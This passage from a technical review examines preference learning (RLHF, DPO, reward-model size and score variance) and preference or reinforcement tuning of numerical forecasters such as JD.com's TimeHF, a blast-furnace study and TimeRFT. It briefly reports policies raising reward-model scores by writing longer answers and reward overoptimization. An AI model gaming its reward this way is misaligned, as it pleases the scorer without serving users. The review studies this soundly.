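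Razin and colleagues tested implicit scores on a puzzle whose solution is a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. A policy with 1 billion parameters ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly by its implicit scores, against 98.0% for a separate reward model, but it never produced a correct route. Razin and colleagues think implicit scores are usually less accurate than separate reward models because they depend too much on particular words. When they trained on sentences that agree or disagree with a statement and then tested paraphrases, the implicit scores ranked about 2% of pairs correctly, while the separate reward models ranked all of them correctly.

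These results weaken one piece of evidence for the explanation, but they don't account for the tests with two-word summaries and ROUGE-L. They are also a reason to be wary of direct training, because a policy can learn to rank pairs without learning to produce the right output. This can happen even in a two-class classifier. Suppose the reference model gives the right class a probability of 1% and DPO raises it to 2.7%. The implicit score is now higher for the right class, but the classifier still outputs the wrong one.

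In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), whether RLHF or DPO does better depends instead on which network is too limited. If the policy can't represent the best behaviour but the reward model can represent the true reward, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO can still find the best policy and RLHF may not. The paper also shows that when only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward, a reward model's error can shrink in proportion to $k \log d / n$ for $n$ preference pairs, while DPO's shrinks no faster than $d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, those numerators are about 69 and 1,000, ignoring constants. Raters in a narrow task may well care about only a few features, which would favour a reward model, but a small network of either kind may also be too limited.

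Judging an answer is not always easier than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one study that found judging no easier on factual questions and another that found models were better at producing answers than at judging them. In the paper's own experiments with invented facts, judging was reliably easier only within a certain range of exposure to the training data.

### Summaries, forecasts and classes

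Summarization fits the argument well, because a short rule can judge a long output and many different summaries are acceptable. Having many acceptable answers also matters outside text. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) trains a scorer for robot actions. One model proposes several actions, and the scorer picks the best. The paper cites a theoretical result for tasks in which experts' correct solutions differ widely. As the amount of data $n$ grows, the shortfall from imitating experts shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{1/n}$, and the shortfall with a learned scorer in proportion to $1/n$. A hundred times more data would cut the first to a tenth and the second to a hundredth.

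Forecasting lacks that advantage when closeness to the outcome is the standard. Suppose a reward model has to predict which of two sales forecasts, $a$ and the higher $b$, will turn out closer. Forecast $a$ wins if sales fall below the midpoint, so

$$P(a \text{ is closer}) = F\!\left(\frac{a+b}{2} \,\Big|\, x\right)$$

where $F(\cdot \mid x)$ gives the probability that sales stay below a level, given the inputs $x$. A reward model that gets this right for every pair has learned the whole distribution of sales. The best forecast by this standard is the median of that distribution, so a developer who had such a reward model could read the forecast straight from it. Judging is at least as hard as producing, just as in the ROUGE-L test.

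A planner can judge some qualities of a forecast without knowing the outcome. For example, they can see that a 28-day forecast has lost the weekly cycle or falls below zero. A reward model could probably learn to detect such flaws from a small number of preference pairs, but a developer could also write many of these checks as formulas.

For classification, the equivalence is almost exact. A network that scores every class for an input is already a classifier, because a softmax turns its scores into probabilities. For example, with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference model, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Swamy and colleagues make the same point about any single-step task. Training a second classifier to guide the first makes sense mainly if the second is larger, or if it sees information the first won't have in use, such as a biopsy result that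 arrives after the scan. The second classifier's probabilities can then serve as targets for supervised fine-tuning of the first on unlabelled inputs, without reinforcement learning.

### How small a reward model can be

If judging outputs is easier than generating them, a reward model might need fewer parameters than the policy. Swamy and colleagues found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size, and that much larger ones were no better. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) used reward models with 150 million and 400 million parameters.

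Pan started from ModernBERT, a language model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, whereas chat models read only from left to right. The input contains an instruction, two numbered responses and a sentence stating which response is better, with the number left blank for the model to fill in. This worked much better than adding an ordinary classification layer. Pan trained separate models for chat, reasoning (mathematics and code) and safety (when to refuse a request), and one model on all the data. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, where guessing would score 50%.

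| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large specialists | 400 million | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| Base specialists | 150 million | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Large, all domains at once | 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 400 million | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

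The large reasoning specialist matched a model 175 times its size. Specializing also mattered more than size within Pan's own models, where the 150-million-parameter specialists beat the larger all-in-one model on chat and reasoning and came within a point on safety. These results are encouraging for narrow tasks. Chat was the weak point, and extra fine-tuning on conversations raised the large specialist's score only to 83.9%.

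The comparison favours Pan's models, as Pan acknowledges, because they receive both responses at once, while the official benchmark has a model score each response separately. The pairwise format also affects their use in training, because they return a choice instead of a score. To rank eight outputs by comparing every pair, a developer would need 28 comparisons, or 56 to check each pair in both orders, while an ordinary reward model needs eight scores.

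These small models had large training sets, with about 42,000 pairs for the safety specialists, about 55,000 for the reasoning specialists and more than 180,000 for the chat specialists. A company with 3,000 expert comparisons shouldn't expect the same accuracy. Pan also didn't use the models to train a policy, and small reward models may work less well for that than on a benchmark. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores largely by writing longer answers, while one trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept its answer length much steadier. A higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better policy.

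### Accuracy and the spread of scores

Accuracy on held-out pairs measures how often a reward model scores the better output higher, but not by how much. Reinforcement learning depends on the size of that gap. REINFORCE compares each output's reward with an average, so if the policy's likely outputs all receive nearly the same score, the updates are close to zero.

In an invented example, two reward models score photograph captions. A policy writes captions A, B and C with probability 33% each, and a garbled caption D with probability 1%. Raters would rank them A, B, C, D from best to worst.

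| Caption | Probability | Wide scores | Flat scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 33% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| C | 33% | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| D | 1% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both reward models rank all six pairs correctly, and both use the full range from 0 to 1. But almost all of the flat model's range separates the other captions from one that the policy hardly ever writes. A's reward is 0.37 above the policy's average with the wide scores, but only 0.02 above it with the flat ones. One exact gradient step of the same size on the policy's logits raises A's probability from 33% to 37.1% with the wide scores and to 33.1% with the flat ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy writes A 98% of the time under the wide scores and 37% under the flat ones.

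Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call this spread the reward variance and measure it over the policy's own outputs for one input. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a set amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the average variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold. Training can therefore be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model.

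Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using a strong reward model instead of human judgement as the true reward. A reward model trained only on a standard dataset correctly ranked 76.2% of that dataset's pairs but only 58.7% of pairs of the policy's own outputs, and its rewards had a variance of 0.314. One trained only on the policy's outputs correctly ranked 63.0% of the dataset's pairs and 66.0% of the policy's, with a variance of 0.630. A developer who looked only at accuracy on the dataset would choose the first, but the experiments found that reward models of that kind trained the policy poorly. Razin and colleagues also reduced the variance of the true reward without changing how it ranked outputs. This version was perfectly accurate, yet it trained the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the data,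 improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including the one whose variance was deliberately reduced.

The reward model's accuracy still matters. In longer runs with a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, an effect called overoptimization. Among publicly available reward models, training with the highest-variance one raised that model's scores the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best policy. The best reward model also differed between policies, so one that works for a forecaster or captioner may not suit its replacement.

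Multiplying every score by ten does not reliably fix scores that are too close together. When training estimates the update from samples, scaling also multiplies the noise, and in preliminary tests by Razin and colleagues it did not change the pattern. A classifier with a few classes avoids the sampling noise, but scaling would still magnify errors in the scores. The spread of scores doesn't matter if the reward model only picks the best of several finished outputs, because only their ranking counts. A reward model that picks outputs well may still be bad for training. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three kinds of reward model performed about equally well at picking outputs, but policies trained with two of them quickly got worse under PPO.

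Computed rewards can also differ very little between samples, even when the formula is exact. If a forecaster's samples are 99, 100 and 101 units and actual sales were 140, the absolute errors are 41, 40 and 39. Drawing samples from a wider range would give the policy more to learn from.

A developer can check for this before training by sampling several outputs for each input from the current policy and scoring them. Wang and colleagues use such samples to predict the effect of changing the reward model, by calculating for each input the covariance between a feature of the outputs, such as length, and the change in score. If scores rise more for longer outputs, the policy should start to produce longer ones. With 16 outputs for each of 200 inputs, the method correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which it gave a consistent forecast. It also ranked changes to the reward model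 by how much they would widen the gap between the reward model's scores and those of stronger judges. That ranking held only for the first 30 steps and had reversed by step 200.

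## Preference tuning of numerical forecasts

PPO and DPO use the probabilities of a model's outputs, but a forecaster that returns only numbers, such as "103 units", doesn't provide any. It also returns the same forecast every time it gets the same input, so a developer can't sample several forecasts and reinforce the better ones. Qi and colleagues add that many forecasters predict all future steps at once, which doesn't suit the step-by-step error signal that normally trains PPO's critic.

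### From a number to a probability

The usual repair treats the forecast $f$ as the mean of a normal distribution with a fixed variance $\sigma^2$. The log-probability of any value $y$ (strictly, its log density) is then

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = -\frac{(y-f)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

This turns probabilities into squared errors, which a developer can calculate for any forecaster. The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model becomes $(f - f_{\mathrm{ref}})^2 / 2\sigma^2$, so the KL penalty keeps the two models' forecasts close together. Image generators present a similar problem, because the probability of a finished image is too hard to calculate. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a version of DPO for them that compares squared errors in removing noise from the chosen and rejected images.

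Qi and colleagues set the variance to 1 for every forecast instead of having the model learn it, so a steady product and an erratic one get the same uncertainty. A fixed variance also makes the result depend on the units. A miss of 20 units lowers the log-probability by 200, but if the data record sales in thousands, the same miss lowers it by only 0.0002. Developers therefore need to put all their series on a common scale before tuning.

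The fixed width also changes what DPO aims for. Let $y_c$ be the chosen forecast and $y_r$ the rejected one. With a variance of 1, the quantity inside DPO's logistic function becomes

$$\beta\,(y_c - y_r)(f - f_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The squares of $f$ cancel, leaving an expression that is linear in $f$. If the chosen forecast is the higher of the two, raising $f$ always lowers the loss, even when $f$ is already far above the chosen forecast. In a two-class classifier, the same loss moves the probability of the chosen class towards 100%, as the developer wants. But a normal distribution of fixed width can only shift along the number line. As it moves further past both forecasts, the ratio of its density at the chosen forecast to its density at the rejected one keeps growing, although both densities become tiny. This is a numerical version of the DPO problem in which the probabilities of the chosen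 and rejected outputs both fall.

### JD.com's experiment

Qi and colleagues built TimeHF for JD.com, a Chinese online retailer that uses sales forecasts to reorder stock automatically. The largest version has 6 billion parameters, but they tested preference tuning on one with 300 million. Their algorithm, timeseries policy optimization (TPO), learns from preference pairs without a reward model or a critic. According to the paper's appendix, business experts forecast sales in their own sectors, and the researchers paired these forecasts with the large model's. The experts then marked the forecast with the smaller error as good. This produced 4,532 pairs, with the number per sector ranging from 47 in fashion to 1,711 in food and lifestyle.

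The test covered more than 30,000 products from April 2024 onwards. The table shows the relative improvement in forecast accuracy over JD.com's existing system, which combines several machine-learning models.

| Training of the 300-million-parameter model | Improvement over the old system |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 9.47% |
| SFT | 10.98% |
| SFT, then PPO | 10.98% |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.15% |
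| SFT, then RLOO | 11.36% |
| SFT, then TPO without its error terms | 12.34% |
| SFT, then full TPO | 14.77% |

TPO added 3.79 percentage points to SFT's result, while increasing the pretrained model from 300 million to 6 billion parameters added only 1.21. PPO's result was identical to SFT's, which suggests that PPO barely changed the model. Qi and colleagues argue that PPO and RLOO cannot be applied directly to forecasters of this kind, but they don't explain how they adapted the two algorithms for the comparison. The weak results may therefore reflect the adaptation more than the algorithms.

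Long-tail products, which sell rarely, gained the most from TPO. Their improvement over the old system rose from 9.46% after SFT to 29.51% after TPO. Improvement rose by about 2 points for bestsellers, 5 for seasonal items and 3 for new products.

The accuracy measure may account for part of the long-tail gain. Accuracy is one minus the ratio of the error in total sales over an ordering period to actual sales. As with the planners' percentage errors, the penalty is limited for forecasts that are too low but not for those that are too high. If a product sells 1 unit in 60% of periods and 6 units in the other 40%, it sells 3 on average, but always forecasting 3 gives an average accuracy of −40%, while always forecasting 1 gives 67%. Training could therefore raise measured accuracy a great deal just by lowering forecasts for rarely sold products, even though a shop that ordered only 1 unit would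 often run out.

JD.com has used TimeHF since December 2024 to reorder about 20,000 products. Qi and colleagues report that its forecasts are 33.21% more accurate than those of the previous system, but they don't say how much of the improvement comes from preference tuning.

TPO's gains were small on four public benchmarks of electricity-transformer readings, called ETT, where it reduced the SFT model's MSE by 3.9%, 1.1%, 3.2% and 0.8%. On the two benchmarks with the larger gains, most of the improvement was in the shorter forecasts. On the first, for example, TPO reduced the error by 7.2% for 21-step forecasts and by 0.7% for 96-step forecasts.

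### A reward that doesn't peak at the good forecast

TPO's reward depends on how close the model's forecast is to each forecast in the pair. It takes the log-probability of $f$ under a normal distribution centred on the good forecast, and subtracts its log-probability under one centred on the bad forecast. With a variance of 1, the difference is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(f-y_c)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(f-y_r)^2 = (y_c-y_r)\left(f-\frac{y_c+y_r}{2}\right)$$

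This reward is linear in $f$, with the same slope as DPO's apart from the factor $\beta$. Suppose the good forecast is 1.0 and the bad one is 0.9. A forecast of 1.0 then gets a reward of 0.005, while a forecast of 2.0 gets 0.105, which is 21 times as much. Qi and colleagues intend the reward to draw the model towards the good forecast. The first term alone would do this because it peaks at the good forecast, but subtracting the second term removes that peak.

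The KL penalty brings a peak back, though not necessarily in the right place. In the paper's formula it works out as $\beta(f-f_0)^2/2$, where $f_0$ is the SFT model's forecast. The reward minus the penalty is then highest at

$$f = f_0 + \frac{y_c-y_r}{\beta}$$

If the SFT model's own forecast is the bad one, a $\beta$ of 1 puts the peak on the good forecast, at 1.0. A $\beta$ of 0.5 moves it to 1.1, and a $\beta$ of 0.1 moves it to 1.9.

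TPO's printed objective multiplies the reward by a policy ratio, as PPO does. PPO's ratio compares the probabilities that the new and old policies give to the same sampled output. TPO's formula instead evaluates each policy's forecast under a normal distribution centred on that same forecast, with a variance of 1. The density at the centre is always about 0.399, so the ratio seems always to equal one. If the code followed this formula and treated the reward as a constant during each update, as is usual, the reward would not affect training. Yet TPO without its error terms did better than SFT, so the code presumably differs from the formula. The formula also adds the error terms to the reward, although training should lower the errors and raise the reward.

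Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRFT*, avoid this problem with a forecaster that outputs a probability distribution. They sample eight forecasts for each input and hold them fixed while they update the model. Their ratio also equals one at the update, but it still guides training because changing the model's parameters changes the probability of each fixed forecast. They compute the rewards with a formula and use no raters.

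TPO's error terms are ordinary squared errors, one for each forecast in the pair:

$$\alpha\,(f-y_c)^2 + \omega\,(f-y_r)^2$$

Their sum is smallest when $f$ is a weighted average of the two forecasts. Qi and colleagues got their best result with weights of 0.8 for the good forecast and 0.2 for the bad one, so these terms pull the model towards that blend, which is 0.98 in the example. Neither term pushes the model away from the bad forecast. Dropping the bad forecast's term reduced the improvement over the old system from 14.77% to 13.23%, and equal weights reduced it to 10.84%, slightly below SFT alone. The 14.77% is the best of seven settings, and Qi and colleagues don't mention a separate set of products for choosing between them.

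### Other explanations for the gain

It seems odd that a model would improve by moving towards forecasts that experts marked as bad. The explanation depends on where the forecasts came from, which the paper describes inconsistently. The main text says they come from small forecasting models built by JD.com's analysts, which it treats as proxies for the analysts' expertise. It later describes the bad forecast as the SFT model's own. In the appendix, experts make forecasts themselves, and either the expert's forecast or the large model's can be the good one. For the ETT benchmarks, engineers labelled forecasts from the large model and three standard forecasters (PatchTST, iTransformer and Autoformer).

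If the bad forecast is the SFT model's own, its error term is another penalty for moving away from that model. If it comes from a different forecaster, TPO may be teaching the model to average forecasts, which helps when forecasters make different mistakes. Suppose the good and bad forecasts have uncorrelated errors with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The best blend is then 80% good forecast and 20% bad, with an MSE of 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8, compared with 1 for the good forecast alone. The best weights depend on the size of the errors and their correlation. With the same standard deviations but a correlation of 0.5, the best blend would give the bad forecast no weight.

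Averaging forecasts doesn't require preference pairs. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2026) treats weighted combinations of several models' forecasts as a separate family of methods, in which developers can learn the weights from past data.

The ETT results are compatible with averaging but don't establish it. For the 21-step forecasts on the first benchmark, PatchTST and iTransformer had errors of about 0.31, and TPO reduced the SFT model's error from 0.355 to 0.329. On the third benchmark, all three other forecasters were worse than the SFT model, but TPO still reduced its error from 0.215 to 0.200. Averaging with a weaker forecaster can reduce a model's error if the two make different enough errors.

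The improvement could also come from extra information about outcomes. The ETT pairs come from the benchmarks' validation sets, while SFT used only the training sets. If the engineers judged forecasts by their errors, the 10,585 labels gave the model information about outcomes that were not in the SFT data. JD.com's labels also depend on actual sales, so the model may have benefited from 4,532 extra stretches of sales history, unless SFT had already used them.

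To separate these explanations, Qi and colleagues would need to train the SFT model further on the good forecasts alone, for the same number of steps. They could do the same with the 80/20 blend and with actual sales for the same products and dates. They tested TPO without its error terms but not without its reward, so the results don't show what ordinary supervised training on these forecasts would achieve.

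Training on the good forecasts might even work better than training on actual sales. A product that sells 2 units a week on average may sell none one week and 7 the next, and an expert's forecast of 3 is closer to the average than either. Suppose weekly sales vary around their average with a standard deviation of 3, while expert forecasts have no consistent bias and miss that average by a standard deviation of 1. One forecast is then as useful as nine weeks of sales for estimating the average. This could help explain the large gain for long-tail products, but the useful information would be in the experts' forecasts, and the model could learn it through SFT.

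### The blast-furnace study

Calix, Okosun and colleagues (2025), in *A Preferences Corpus and Annotation Scheme for Human-Guided Alignment of Time-Series GPTs*, applied preference tuning to a smaller industrial problem. The amount of silicon in a blast furnace's molten iron indicates the furnace's temperature. Workers drain the iron every few hours, and a forecast of the silicon level for the next nine batches would help them correct problems early. The researchers had data on about 1,300 batches from a steel plant in the American Midwest. Their forecaster is a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, and the example settings in the paper imply about 19 million parameters. They first trained it to minimize MSE. They also tested the method on about 19,000 public readings of household energy use, with the aim of forecasting how much energy appliances used.

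The annotator saw a chart with the actual silicon line and two forecasts, and picked the forecast that looked more like the actual line. A formula could have picked the closer forecast, but a person may pay more attention to the shape of the line.

At first, the model's two forecasts were too similar for people to tell apart. So the researchers added noise and used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, at a rate of 0.8. With about 80% of the affected units off, even the forecast people prefer is likely to be worse than the intact model's. Suppose the actual value is 1.02 and the intact model forecasts 1.00. If dropout produces forecasts of 0.9 and 1.3, the annotator picks 0.9, and training on that choice pushes the model's forecast below 1.00, further from the actual value.

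The method's loss, score-based preference optimization (SPO), compares the model's new forecast with the chosen and rejected ones:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{MSE}(f,y_r)-\mathrm{MSE}(f,y_c)}{T}\right) + \beta\,\mathrm{MSE}(f,f_0)$$

Here $f_0$ is the model's forecast before preference tuning. The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss, with the negative MSE divided by a temperature $T$ in place of a reward. The second part replaces the KL penalty. Calix and colleagues used a $T$ of 0.1 and a $\beta$ of 0.3. If the new forecast's MSE is 0.2 against the chosen forecast and 0.8 against the rejected one, the first part of the loss is 0.0025, so the pair has almost no further effect on training.

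The evaluation compared the model before and after SPO on five stretches of each dataset, using ten metrics for each of the nine forecast steps. The table shows how many metrics improved.

| Dataset | Steps 1–4 | Steps 5–9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 120 of 200 | 236 of 250 | 356 of 450 |
| Household energy | 137 of 200 | 187 of 250 | 324 of 450 |

The paper describes both totals as an "ideal case" and says that other runs can do worse. A method with no real effect would improve about half of the metrics on average, but the metrics in one run tend to rise and fall together, so a lucky run could improve far more than half. Two of the measures, R² and root mean squared error, always rank forecasts of the same data in the same order. The 450 metrics are therefore much weaker evidence than 450 independent tests. The counts also don't show how large the improvements were.

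Most of the silicon gains were in the later steps, although early steps may matter most to operators, according to the paper. In one of the five stretches, only 5 of the 40 early metrics improved. The study also had no comparison model given the same amount of extra training with ordinary MSE, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training itself.

### Why the forecast can overshoot

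SPO has the same weakness as TPO's reward, because the difference between two squared errors is again a straight line in $f$. Suppose the chosen forecast is 1.0, the rejected one is 0.9, and the model's forecast before tuning was 0.95. With the study's settings, the loss is

$$\log\!\left(1+e^{-2(f-0.95)}\right) + 0.3\,(f-0.95)^2$$

| Forecast | Preference loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
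| 0.95 | 0.693 | 0.000 | 0.693 |
| 1.00 | 0.644 | 0.001 | 0.645 |
| 1.30 | 0.403 | 0.037 | 0.440 |
| 1.63 | 0.229 | 0.139 | 0.367 |
| 2.50 | 0.044 | 0.721 | 0.765 |

The total is lowest where the two parts have equal and opposite slopes:

$$2\,\sigma\big(-2(f-0.95)\big) = 0.6\,(f-0.95)$$

The solution is about 1.63, which is 0.63 above the annotator's preferred forecast. Moving from 0.95 to 1.0 barely reduces the loss, because the two forecasts in the pair are so close that matching the better one hardly changes the difference in their errors. A $\beta$ of about 9.5 would minimize the loss at 1.0 for this pair, but other pairs would need other values. Calix and colleagues got their best results with a $\beta$ between 0.2 and 0.4, and found that values above 0.5 hindered the model.

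Actual training probably doesn't go this far, because it lasts only three to five passes through the data and the same parameters are fitted to many pairs. Pairs can also balance each other. If, in a second pair for the same input, 1.0 is preferred to 1.1, the lowest average loss for the two pairs is at about 0.98. In a fixed dataset, however, chance determines whether an input has rejected forecasts on both sides of the actual value.

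Fresh comparisons correct the overshoot because they include the model's current forecasts. Suppose the actual value is 1.0 and the model, having moved to 1.63, produces forecasts of 1.58 and 1.68. The annotator picks 1.58. Adding this pair to the original moves the forecast with the lowest average loss from 1.63 to about 1.15, and further rounds could bring it closer to 1.0. The original dataset has no forecasts near 1.63, so it contains no evidence that 1.63 is too high. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions online versions of DPO that generate new pairs in this way.

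When the actual value is available, as it was to these annotators, training on it directly is simpler. Squared error is lowest at the actual value, so training doesn't push the forecast past it. TPO's error terms partly prevent such overshooting by pulling the forecast back towards the pair, which may be why removing them reduced the improvement by 2.4 points.

### Later work

No other group seems to have repeated either experiment. JD.com's sales data and the furnace data are private, but Calix and colleagues released their code and the household-energy preferences.

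Recent work on forecasting has made little use of human preferences. Xie and colleagues cover research up to April 2026, and none of the methods they describe for changing a forecaster's parameters learns from preferences. *LangTime* (2025) calls RLHF underexplored for time series and adapts PPO to forecasting. *Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the human rater to save money and avoid subjective feedback.

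Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Forecast Editing for Time-Series Foundation Models*, use expert judgements to edit forecasts without changing the model. Their system, DEFT, takes several forecasts from a time-series foundation model and splits each into a smooth trend and a remainder that contains the seasonal pattern. It combines trends and remainders from different forecasts, and an expert rates each result or compares it with another forecast. DEFT then creates new candidates around the best trends and remainders, and repeats the process until the expert has made a fixed number of judgements. The expert judges complete forecasts, but each judgement provides information about both parts. Because the expert keeps judging new candidates, a forecast that overshoots can lose the next comparison.

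Le and colleagues tested DEFT on 78 datasets with 2 to 128 judgements per forecast. With the foundation model TimesFM, DEFT reduced a scaled absolute error by about 16% to 17%, averaged over all budgets and types of feedback. Using the judgements only to pick the best of the model's own quantile forecasts reduced the error by 11% to 12%. With another model, Chronos, picking the best quantile forecast worked about as well as DEFT or slightly better.

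The expert in these tests was a program that compared each candidate with what actually happened, which a planner can't do in advance. The program gave up to 128 answers based on the actual future, and that much information would improve almost any forecast. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested DEFT with people.

They also tested DEFT on simulated atoms, using feedback that didn't depend on the actual future. A program counted how many bonds between neighbouring atoms a forecast distorted beyond a set limit. With 128 judgements, DEFT reduced these distortions by 34%, but the edited forecasts had a higher MSE than the originals. Similarly, a planner who judges forecasts in advance can reject one that looks impossible, but the more plausible one may turn out to be less accurate.

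## Forecasters trained on computed rewards

A forecaster can learn from rewards without human raters or a reward model, because a formula can score each forecast against the actual outcome. Squared error is one such formula, but ordinary training can minimize it directly. Reinforcement learning is therefore worth the extra effort only if it can do something that direct training can't.

### When direct training is not enough

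Direct training uses the derivative of the error, which shows how a small change in the forecast would change the error. Reinforcement learning doesn't need this derivative, because it learns from the scores of sampled forecasts. Suppose the policy is a normal distribution with mean $f$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the outcome is $y$, and the reward is minus the squared error. The expected reward is then

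$$-(f-y)^2 - \sigma^2$$

Its derivative with respect to $f$ is $-2(f-y)$, which direct training would use, and sampling only adds noise. If $f$ is 1 unit too high and $\sigma$ is 1, the derivative is −2, but a single-sample estimate has a standard deviation of about 4.2, even with the average reward as a baseline. It would take about 450 samples to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the derivative.

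Some goals have no useful derivative. For an investor who buys whenever the forecast return is positive, only the forecast's sign matters. If the actual return is +1%, moving the forecast from −0.5% to −0.4% doesn't change the investor's profit, so the derivative is zero and direct training has nothing to follow. Reinforcement learning samples forecasts around the model's output, and when some land above zero, it can make those more likely. Even here, a developer may not need sampling. If the samples are normally distributed with mean $f$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of a positive one is $\Phi(f/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and this has a useful derivative. Trading profit is harder to replace with a smooth formula when each trade has costs and affects later ones.

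Reinforcement learning may also help when a model uses its own forecasts as inputs, so that errors accumulate, or when a language model writes out its reasoning before giving a forecast. The four studies below include examples of both, but none uses trading profit or the direction of change as a reward.

### TimeRFT's reward

Li and colleagues ran their main tests of TimeRFT on the small version of MOIRAI-MoE, a time-series foundation model whose parameter count they don't give. The model forecasts in short blocks called patches, and each patch gets its own reward. The accuracy reward $r_{\mathrm{acc}}$ is $\exp(-\mathrm{MSE})$, calculated after scaling the series by the mean and standard deviation of the actual values. A perfect patch gets 1, and a patch with a scaled MSE of 0.5 gets 0.61. A second reward, $r_{\mathrm{var}}$, compares the pattern of highs and lows within the patch. A third,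 $r_{\mathrm{freq}}$, compares the frequencies in the whole forecast, giving more weight to rapid fluctuations. The total is

$$r = 0.9\,r_{\mathrm{acc}} + 0.1\,r_{\mathrm{var}} + 0.01\,(r_{\mathrm{acc}}\,r_{\mathrm{var}} + r_{\mathrm{acc}}\,r_{\mathrm{freq}})$$

The formula has extra terms because training for accuracy alone can produce forecasts that are too smooth. Every term has a derivative, so this formula could also work for direct training.

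The algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of forecasts for the same input and computes each forecast's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If all the forecasts are poor, the least bad ones still get positive advantages. To prevent this, Li and colleagues add the actual outcome to each group of eight as a ninth member. Suppose four forecasts earn 0.1 and four earn 0.2, for an average of 0.15. GRPO would reinforce the four that earn 0.2. Adding an outcome with a reward of 0.8 raises the average to 0.22, so training makes all eight forecasts less likely.

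TimeRFT compresses rewards above 0.8, so the outcome's raw reward of 1.02 becomes about 0.802. For the sampled forecasts, rewards of 0.85 and 1.00 become 0.8005 and 0.8018, so training hardly distinguishes good forecasts from excellent ones.

TimeRFT also discards training examples that seem too easy or too hard for the pretrained model. An example is too easy if the model's 50% prediction interval contains more than 70% of the actual values, and too hard if its 90% interval contains fewer than 70% of them. A separate filter removes series that look too much like noise.

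### How much of TimeRFT's gain comes from reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues tested TimeRFT on eight datasets, including road traffic, electricity use, weather and air quality, with 5%, 20%, 50% or all of the training data. Its MSE averaged about 10% lower than that of two SFT methods, one that updated the whole model and one that trained only small added matrices.

They also applied TimeRFT's data selection and versions of its variability and frequency rewards to SFT, which helps separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of the other changes. The table shows the MSE after training on all the available data, in units that differ between datasets.

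| Method | Seattle traffic | Electricity transformers | Electricity load |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.421 | 5.411 | 5.379 |
| SFT with TimeRFT's data selection and extra losses | 2.263 | 5.339 | 5.160 |
| GRPO without TimeRFT's reward design or data selection | 2.276 | 5.269 | 4.105 |
| TimeRFT | 2.032 | 4.900 | 3.767 |

The improved version of SFT closed 41%, 14% and 14% of the gap between SFT and TimeRFT. With 20% of the data, it closed 24%, 20% and 9%. That leaves 59% to 91% of the gain for reinforcement learning, but this probably overstates its contribution, because SFT maximized the probability of the actual outcome while the test measured the squared error of an average of 100 sampled forecasts. TimeRFT's reward consists mostly of accuracy, and the improved SFT had no matching term. Training the model directly on the error of its average forecast would show how much of the gain comes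 from rewarding what the test measures.

Training times also differed. On the transformer data, SFT took 14 minutes and TimeRFT took 24 minutes, or 50 minutes with groups of 24 forecasts.

Li and colleagues think SFT overfits when data are scarce, while reinforcement learning exposes the model to a wider range of patterns through its own samples. If so, TimeRFT's advantage should be largest with the least data, but averaged over the eight datasets, it was smallest there. TimeRFT's MSE was 5% lower than that of full SFT with 5% of the data, 12% lower with 20%, 13% lower with 50% and 10% lower with all of it. With 5% of the air-quality data, TimeRFT did worse than SFT. Other results fit the explanation better. SFT on 20% of the weather data made the forecasts worse than they were before tuning. TimeRFT's MSE was also about 6% lower than that of the SFT methods on traffic sensors, transformer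 stations and electricity regions that were not in the training data.

Data selection had the largest effect in the ablations, which remove one component at a time. Without it, MSE rose by 9% on traffic, 6% on transformers and 24% on electricity load. Removing the KL penalty raised MSE by 2%, 2% and 6%. Removing the last term of the reward raised it by 3%, 3% and 9%, although that term can contribute at most 0.02 to a total of 1.02. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the tables don't show how much results vary between runs. The tables also seem to contain a copying mistake, because all four electricity-load errors for a variant with a different reward are identical to those for ordinary TimeRFT on another forecaster, ToTo-1.0.

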